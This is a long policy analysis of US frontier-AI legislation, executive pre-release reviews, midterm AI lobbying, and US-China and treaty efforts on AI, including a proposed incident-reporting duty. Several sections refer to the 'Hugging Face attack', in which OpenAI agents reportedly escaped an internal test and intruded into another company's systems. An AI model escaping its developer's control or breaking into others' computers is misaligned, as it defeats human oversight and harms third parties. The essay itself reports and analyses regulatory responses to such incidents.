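When Dario Amodei called for slower AI development on 12 September, the House was due to sit for only one more week before a break until after the midterms, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could slow down on their own if they wanted to, and that a moratorium would end the country's lead over China.

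The Senate was no closer to acting. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, was working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, but was unsure whether it would "get any traction". Republican senators hardly discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch that week. Senator John Kennedy, also a Republican, wanted to require companies to build a "kill switch" into their systems, but he said in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) that passing an AI bill before the midterms would be impossible.

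### What the government does before a model comes out

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary government review of frontier models. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and lifted them on 30 June. Export controls usually restrict what a company may send abroad, but they can also cover giving technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States. A developer with customers and staff from many countries may therefore have to switch a model off for everyone.

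In July CNBC reported that the White House had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. According to a copy of the report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), the administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

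CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration finished a framework for these reviews in August but did not publish it. The framework was still secret in October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and points out that outsiders don't know which models it covers.

No statute requires a developer to submit a frontier model for review. The June order instructs federal agencies and invites companies to take part. But companies have strong reasons to accept, because the government can hurt them in other ways. Emil Michael, a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that doesn't "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*. When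 Trump rejected new laws in September, he wrote that the government already had "tremendous" power over AI companies.

The courts have set some limits on this power. In February, after a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and labelled the company a security risk. Harris and Cho report that one court permanently blocked a key designation, while an appeals court upheld another. These cases concerned what the government buys, so they don't settle whether it could use export controls to keep a model from American customers.

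Hashim and colleagues describe the current practice as, in effect, approval before release. A company may legally release a model without asking, but the description seems right for a developer that expects to be punished for refusing a review. A binding commitment, as defined here, needs both a published duty and a penalty, and the government has only something like the penalty. Without a published duty, a developer can't be sure what it must do to comply, and the public can't tell whether the reviews are strict. The Cato Institute adds that a president could use the same powers against a model whose political answers he dislikes.

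Public concern probably did little to start these reviews. They began in June, months before the jump in the share of Americans who called AI a priority, and they focus on hacking and national security. A review before release wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack either, because OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test.

### Money can delay a law more easily than write one

AI companies lobby Congress heavily, and opponents can stop a bill at any of the many stages it must pass. Industry influence therefore plausibly explains the lack of a strict law, but it is a poor explanation for the lack of any law. Much of the industry wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws in 2025, and the Republican-controlled Congress did not do so. By 2026, some developers were offering their own draft legislation.

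CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October. The bill would require testing, transparency and independent evaluation, and override certain state laws. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. No other part of the government could suspend a model's development or use.

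Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. According to thezvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI agreed that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act in some important ways, but thought somebody who took safety seriously might limit emergency powers out of distrust for the executive branch.

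Bullock's point should be taken seriously because the administration had already used its powers against Anthropic twice that year. But it doesn't explain why the draft overrides state laws, protecting the company from California as well as from Trump. The draft fits what Culpepper found about quiet politics, in which businesses get what they want by helping to write the rules.

### Low salience explains 2025 better than 2026

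In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would have made developers submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before release. Companies would have had to hand over code, training data and weights on request or face steep daily fines, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill stalled in Congress. Few voters then considered AI a priority, so a senator lost little by ignoring it.

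By the autumn of 2026, voters cared more about AI, but Congress had still passed no law on frontier AI. This isn't strong evidence against the explanation that Congress hadn't acted because voters cared too little. Congress was away for much of the period, and even after the elixir poisonings of 1937, it took eight months to pass a law. But it does show that increased voter concern wasn't enough to produce quick action, even with bills already available.

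Trump's opposition is probably the main reason a strict law couldn't pass in 2025 or 2026, because he could veto it and most Republicans in Congress would have been reluctant to cross him. It can't explain why none passed in 2023 or 2024, when Biden was president. Biden had already imposed a duty on developers without Congress and would very probably have signed a law that did the same. Trump's position also can't explain why Congress rejected preemption, which he wanted.

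### How seriously to take the argument about China

A law that slows only American developers could help Chinese developers catch up, and some of them publish little about safety. This is a more serious objection to an American moratorium than to audits and incident reports, which would take staff time without necessarily delaying a model for long.

The government has also been inconsistent about China. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its advanced chips to approved Chinese customers, and by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, Lau and colleagues report, though none had shipped by then. If staying ahead of China were the overriding aim, the government would probably be at least as wary of selling it chips as of auditing American companies.

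Congress found it easier to agree on restricting chip exports. In November both Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding restrictions to the annual defence bill. These would hurt Nvidia, so powerful companies can't block everything, but in this case competition with China was an argument for the measure.

### Eight committees and a dispute over who decides

The Great American AI Act covered so many subjects that as many as eight House committees could have claimed jurisdiction over it. Its drafters split it into 11 bills to get around this, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The bills that went to the Science Committee cleared it in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act went separately to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

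A special committee on AI might speed up legislation. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own authority. Disputes over committee authority can delay a bill by months, which may be enough to keep it from passing in a two-year Congress. But committees have handled broad bills before when party leaders wanted them to pass, so these disputes are probably a smaller obstacle than the disagreements about substance.

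Members of Congress disagreed widely about AI policy in 2026. Some wanted to put AI safety under the Energy Department, others under the Commerce Department or the Department of Homeland Security. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a permanent ban on superintelligence, while other members wanted standards for tracking AI agents.

Even a bill written in response to the Hugging Face attack might not have covered it. Lieu and a Republican colleague, Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order that a dangerous system be slowed or shut down, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill applies to systems a company offers to others and to incidents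 outside structured testing, whereas the attack began in a test of a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

The best single explanation for why Congress passed neither a weak law nor a moderate one is the dispute over preemption, or whether national rules should override state laws. Many Democrats would not accept national rules that blocked stronger state laws, and many Republicans and companies saw little reason to accept national rules that left those laws in place. Trump would probably have vetoed a strict law. Political spending and the argument about competition with China strengthened both obstacles, and because AI was a low priority for voters, politicians for years risked little by leaving them in place.

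### What the AI industry's money bought in the midterms

The November 2026 elections are a partial test of whether politicians had more to fear from voters or from the industry's money. Two groups spent heavily on opposite sides. The investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, which wants light national regulation. Anthropic and Dario Amodei backed Public First, which wants stricter rules. NDTV Profit reported the spending, using figures from Public First for that group's share.

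| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48 (85%), with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Notable success | Alex Bores lost a New York primary | Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel won House seats |
| Notable failure | Darline Graham lost the Senate race in South Carolina | Bores lost |

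Leading the Future's higher win rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it gave money to many candidates in safe seats. Suppose that 40 of its 48 candidates were almost certain to win and 39 of them did. The group would then have won only 2 of the 8 races in which its money could have mattered, but its overall win rate would still be 85%. These numbers are invented, but they show why anyone judging either group should look only at close races and compare its candidates with similar ones who got no money.

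A group can also have good reason to support a sure winner, who may remember the help when a bill comes up, but this doesn't always work. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulation.

The primary campaign of Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, was the clearest test of each side's political strength. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, but he lost. One primary can't show what decided the result, since voters had other reasons to prefer another candidate. The victory also caused problems for Leading the Future. OpenAI employees protested, Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million, and the group's only named Democratic donor later distanced himself from it.

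Public First's money probably did more to help elect some people who already favoured regulation than to create new supporters. Wiener had already written California's SB 1047 and SB 53 when he declared his candidacy for Congress. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom the group supported, co-wrote the outline of a strict AI bill two weeks after the election, but she had already introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks.

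### How much of the Democratic victory was about AI?

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House, where they needed 218 for a majority, and took the Senate by 56 to 44. AI would have had to decide at least 42 seats to determine control of the House and six to determine control of the Senate, where a Republican vice president breaks ties.

AI could have decided some close races. In the exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centers crucial to their vote. If one in ten of them had switched from the Republican to the Democrat over the issue, that would be 2.3% of all voters, and the margin would have changed by 4.6 points. Nobody has measured how many switched, and some may have switched the other way.

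The usual explanations could account for most of the midterm results without AI. A president's party normally loses seats in midterm elections, and far more voters called the cost of living crucial than said the same of AI. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats in key races. That is plausible for particular places, but it doesn't show how a national majority would have looked without that anger.

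Politicians' beliefs about the result may matter more than its true causes. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser who now works for a progressive advocacy group, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would fear being on the wrong side of voters much more than the industry's spending. He wants them to believe this, but some members did act as if it were true. In November more than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation, and Trahan dropped her bill's ban on stronger state laws.

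The Hugging Face attack and other incidents had also happened since Trahan wrote her first version, so the election wasn't the only possible reason. The Senate's first step after the election was a 73 to 25 vote on 9 November to advance a bill on energy permits, which would also direct regulators to protect households from the costs of data centers, according to Crowell & Moring. One would expect such a bill if senators thought voters were angry about data centers rather than about how developers test models.

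### Three bills with the power to stop a model

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three proposals that would let the government block a dangerous model. One is Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Maloy and two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a draft later. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The comparison below mostly follows Hashim and colleagues.

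| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department |
| Testing | Government evaluators inside companies, before internal or public use | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Power to block a model | Models must meet government standards; the Commerce Secretary can block a release | No release without approval | The government can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding national safety standards |
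| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
| Timing | Emergency powers almost at once; most other duties after 18 months | Introduced in December 2026 | First version introduced in July 2026; summary of the revision published in November |

The first version of the FRONTIER Act would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". It would have applied to companies based partly on their spending on AI development over the previous three years, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The spending test avoids a weakness of the state laws, which rely on revenue and could miss a rich new company that hasn't started selling anything. The revised version adds disclosure and audit duties for companies that use AI to build better AI.

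The MONITOR Act would turn something like the administration's current practice into law. Developers would be legally required to get approval, and the rules would no longer depend on a secret framework. In September, Senator Schiff (2026) had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that every company should be required to have independent monitors, not only those that volunteered. Requiring approval before release leaves a gap, however, because a model can do harm while its developer is still using it internally.

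The SAFE AI Act addresses that gap most directly because it would have government evaluators test models before staff could use them. Of the three, it would have had the best chance of catching the fault behind the Hugging Face attack, but the evaluators might have missed it too because part of the problem was a flawed test environment. The act would also make developers liable for some harm that their models do to others without instructions.

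Its most unusual clause would let CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI models, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people in control of AI research. No state law grants a power nearly this strong. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

Such broad power would be risky in the hands of an administration that has already punished a developer in a dispute over weapons. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises due process and describes the emergency power as limited to serious and immediate danger. Much would depend on how quickly a judge could review an order. Requiring a judge's permission first, as Anthropic proposes, protects a company better but could take too long if a model is already spreading. Letting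 the government order a short halt immediately, with a court hearing within days, seems a better compromise.

### From three bills to one law

Each of the three bills will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Obernolte said in September that the separate pieces of his package could be ready for a vote in December, and Lieu wants Congress to pass his kill switch bill before it adjourns. But on 4 December AP reported that members still hadn't agreed whether national rules should override state ones.

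In the new Congress, supporters would have to reintroduce a bill and get it through committees in both chambers. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 56 Democrats would need at least four Republicans even if they all voted for it. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. With every Democrat in favour and every member voting, that would require 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. In early December, only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican author, and Obernolte hadn't signed on to Trahan's new version.

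Trump might sign a milder bill. Owen Daniels, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, told AP that Democrats could try to align their proposals with the legislative framework the White House published in March. In it, the White House asked Congress to protect children and restrain electricity costs, among other things. A law on those subjects could do almost nothing to regulate frontier models.

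The old trade, in which companies accepted national duties in return for relief from state laws, has also become harder to make. The three bills let states keep stronger laws, which won over some Democrats and safety advocates but removed what many Republicans and companies wanted most. The sponsors may have to offer something else, such as protection from some lawsuits for companies that pass an audit, or wait for an accident that makes a national law too hard to oppose.

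If Congress acted quickly and Trump signed the SAFE AI Act in March 2027, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other duties still wouldn't apply until about September 2028.

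## Has concern led states to bind one another?

An American law on frontier AI would not restrict developers in most other countries, which is one reason campaigners and some AI executives want governments to bind one another. By early December 2026, governments had signed several declarations on AI and one treaty, which was not in force. The United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks and to set up a way to warn each other about serious incidents.

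In a declaration, governments jointly state what they believe or intend, but a government that later ignores it breaks no law. A dialogue is an agreement to keep meeting and may produce nothing beyond the meetings. A treaty creates duties under international law. Usually, a government first signs it, then ratifies it (gives its final consent, often after a vote in parliament), and the treaty takes effect once enough governments have ratified.

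| Step | Kind | What governments agreed | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Declaration | The most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Declaration and ministerial statement | To work out when a model's risks would be severe | 27 countries and the EU for the statement, without China |
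| Council of Europe, September 2024 | Treaty, not in force | To keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | 20 countries and the EU |
| Paris, February 2025 | Declaration | AI should be inclusive and sustainable | About 60 signatories, including China; the US and Britain refused |
| United Nations, August 2025 | Scientific panel and yearly dialogue | To collect evidence and discuss policy | All UN members may join the dialogue |
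| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration | To widen access to AI and cooperate voluntarily | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the US and China |
| Washington, September 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel | To discuss risks and benefits and report incidents | The US and China |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Spoken understanding | To keep humans involved in military decisions | The US and China |

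### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government called the Bletchley summit a few months after the 2023 pause letter, when prominent scientists were warning about human extinction. Expert alarm was very probably one reason for the summit. It had some lasting results, including the scientific review that Bengio leads, and Britain and the United States each announced a government institute for testing AI models.

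Later summits focused less on catastrophic risk. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry, and Britain complained that the declaration said too little about national security. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi text a year later, probably because it committed them to so little. Public fear of AI was not falling over this period, so it can't have determined how seriously governments took the danger at these summits.

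The UN's new bodies were designed to have little power. The panel's 40 experts summarise research but are not allowed to tell governments what to do, and its mandate excludes military AI. Even so, the United States voted against appointing its members in February 2026.

### A treaty that needs four more ratifications

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, separate from the EU. It began negotiating its convention on AI in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so recent fear of frontier models did not prompt the negotiations.

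The Council of Europe text (2024) requires governments to have measures for finding and reducing AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Where appropriate, these must include testing before a system's first use. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to complain to an authority. Each government must also appoint an independent overseer, consider whether to ban certain uses, and report on its progress within two years.

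The convention's exemptions cover much of what worries people about frontier AI. It doesn't apply to national defence, and governments needn't apply it to protecting national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A lawyer might argue that the Hugging Face attack fits this exception, but ordinary training of a new model would usually fall outside the convention.

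The convention gives governments more freedom in how they treat private companies than in how they treat their own agencies. They can apply its principles to companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles and Ukraine chose other measures, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU declared that it would apply the convention to companies through its AI Act, so the convention adds few new duties for developers that sell in Europe.

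The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and in late October it was still the only one of the 21 signatories to have done so. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member countries of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from member countries. The convention takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification, so it could not do so before February 2027. China took no part in drafting it and could join only by invitation, with the consent of every party.

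Even if the convention were in force, it would fall well short of a binding commitment as defined here. It has no court and no penalties. Governments are to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and any party can leave with about three months' notice.

The lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). He means that it has the form of a treaty but has so far worked mainly as a signal. A government that signs gets credit for supporting human rights without immediately having to change its laws. Signing still has some legal effect, because the general law of treaties bars a signatory from defeating the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. Portfolio attributes the delay in ratification partly to parliamentary votes and legal reviews, and partly to governments' caution about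 the conference of members, which would begin interpreting the convention once it took effect.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held a round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks lapsed when Trump took office.

In May 2026, Beijing confirmed plans for a new dialogue with the US on AI governance. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reports that both countries feared misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs. The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue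 and create a channel for reporting incidents.

The White House calls its dialogue with China a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government calls it an "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments' accounts otherwise match. *Urgent* (2026), the announcement from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, doesn't define an incident or give a deadline for reporting one.

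In mid-November, the United States and China were still building a direct channel to alert each other to superintelligence incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handles relations with China, said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

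Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent described what they had agreed about military AI, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions. Under the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Under the second, no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first would cover an AI system that picks a single target, but the second might not.

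VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appears in none of the statements released after the talks, so those statements can't settle which version is right. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported Xi as saying more generally that the two countries should keep AI under human control. The understanding is therefore looser than a declaration. It also concerns military use of AI and doesn't limit how developers train or test their models.

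Public alarm in the summer of 2026 can't have caused the dialogue, because Beijing confirmed it two months before the Hugging Face attack. The incident channel is more plausibly a response to the attack. But a government might want such a channel even if its voters were indifferent, since it would need to know whether an intrusion by a foreign AI agent was an accident or an act of war. Public concern may have made the agreement more attractive to announce.

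### Red lines and a ban on superintelligence

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations published the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the UN General Assembly. The signatories included Nobel laureates, former heads of state, and a few senior staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for, and on strong means of enforcing those limits. The call left the exact list to governments, but its examples included systems that copy themselves without permission and putting AI in control of nuclear weapons.

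Two days later Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to centrally control AI. He wasn't replying to the appeal, but he made fairly clear that the United States would not support it. By early December 2026 governments had not announced the kind of agreement the appeal sought. The Shenzhen understanding comes closest to one of the appeal's examples, but it has no text or enforcement.

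The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, a former Democratic national security adviser. More than 100,000 other people eventually signed. In a poll that the institute published alongside the statement, 64% of American adults thought superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe or should never be built.

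No major government adopted the ban as policy. A few American legislators want one, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, who called in November 2026 for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Speaking in Shenzhen that month, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports. He also said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. These positions are consistent if he wants each country to write its own rules, which would not bind either country to the other.

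### When would a rival cheat?

A government that limits its own developers risks falling behind a rival that only pretends to do the same. Whether cheating pays depends on how likely the cheat is to be caught. Let G be what a country expects to gain by secretly breaking a limit, L what it would lose if caught, and p the chance that others catch it in time. Cheating pays if

(1 − p) × G > p × L

which is the same as saying that p is below G / (G + L).

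If a country would gain 10 by cheating undetected and lose 20 if caught, to use invented numbers, cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below one in three, so fairly poor inspections would be enough to deter it. If the gain is 100, because the country expects superintelligence to give it a decisive military advantage, inspectors would have to catch more than 83% of violations. The belief that AI will be enormously powerful therefore makes an agreement both more urgent and harder to keep.

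This changes if the country thinks superintelligence would escape its control. G then has to include the damage the country would do to itself, and may be small or even negative. Much of the disagreement about whether a treaty is possible is about whether leaders fear the technology more than they fear the other side having it first.

### Counting chips and checking what they do

Large training runs are hard to hide completely. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for training in 2024, performs about 10^15 operations a second at best and perhaps 40% of that in practice. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, would take about 29,000 of them 100 days. A site that size uses tens of megawatts of electricity, so satellite images and power records can help reveal it.

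However, an inspector who finds the building doesn't know what the chips are computing, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights it was working on, and the developer would keep a record of the whole run, including its data and code. Inspectors would repeat randomly chosen stages and check whether the results matched the fingerprints. If a developer had hidden a run, it would have fingerprints that its records couldn't explain.

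The method works only for chips inspectors know about. Mint reports that American investigators were looking into possible chip smuggling, and Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies were ordering few American chips while they built their own. Export limits may slow Chinese developers, but they also encourage China to make chips that don't appear in American sales records. Inspections could also expose a company's trade secrets, and each government would suspect the other of using the inspections to spy.

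Better training methods also make any fixed limit less useful. If they cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, which is close to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, then after two years about 3,200 chips could do what once took 29,000. Inspectors would have to watch much smaller sites, or governments would have to keep lowering the limit.

These difficulties count strongly against a treaty that caps training, but only weakly against a treaty on reporting incidents. If an AI agent breaks into a foreign company, that company may find out without any inspection, as Hugging Face did.

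### Promising what a government can't deliver at home

A US president can credibly promise another country only what the law lets him require of American companies. When the United States argued for the Montreal Protocol, it already had national rules on CFCs. It has no comparable federal law on frontier AI. State laws make developers report certain incidents to state officials, but the federal government has no general right to the same information. If Washington promised to warn Beijing about an escaped American model, it might not learn of the escape in time to do so.

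China has somewhat more regulation to build on. Since 2023 it has required many companies to register AI services and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. But these rules mostly cover what chatbots may say and don't limit the training of powerful models.

Lundgren and Tallberg found that American voters had no clear preference for international rules in particular, and voters do little to push for them. A formal American treaty also needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, so even a popular one could fail.

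### Shared danger against rivalry

Those who think a binding agreement is possible can point out that neither government wants criminals to have AI that helps with cyberattacks or weapons, and that neither gains from mistaking an accident for an attack. A Chinese commentary on the May summit (Fudan University, 2026) calls the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising". The nuclear powers were also bitter rivals when they agreed to the test ban.

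The opposing case starts with what the two governments do outside the meetings. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. *Xi Comes to Washington*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, describes the relationship's ceiling as "low and firmly constrained".

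Even a channel for emergencies can fail when relations are bad. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Rivalry seems to be the better explanation for the lack of limits on training, because such limits would require each side to give up something it badly wants. It explains less convincingly why the two countries couldn't make incident reports compulsory, since they would give up little by reporting and both have already said they want to do it.

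### A first binding term

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar duty in 1971. They agreed to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. A version for AI could have four parts:

- **A duty.** Each government tells the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI system from its territory has entered computers in the other country without permission, or has escaped its developer's control and could do so.
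- **A check.** Technical staff from both countries examine the records of any incident that one side says the other concealed.
- **A penalty.** If they confirm that a government hid an incident, the other may suspend a benefit named in advance, such as certain export licences.
- **A slow exit.** A government that wants to leave gives a year's notice and must still report anything that happens during that year.

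Governments would probably resist the check and the penalty most, since both could expose intelligence operations. A treaty without them would be more like the test ban, which works without a penalty because violations are easy to detect. AI incidents are harder to attribute. If an agent built on a Chinese model breaks into an American hospital's computers, investigators may not be able to tell whether a laboratory lost control of the agent or a criminal downloaded the model and used it for the attack.

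The term would also need a law in each country that makes developers tell their own government first, with a deadline shorter than 24 hours for the most serious cases.
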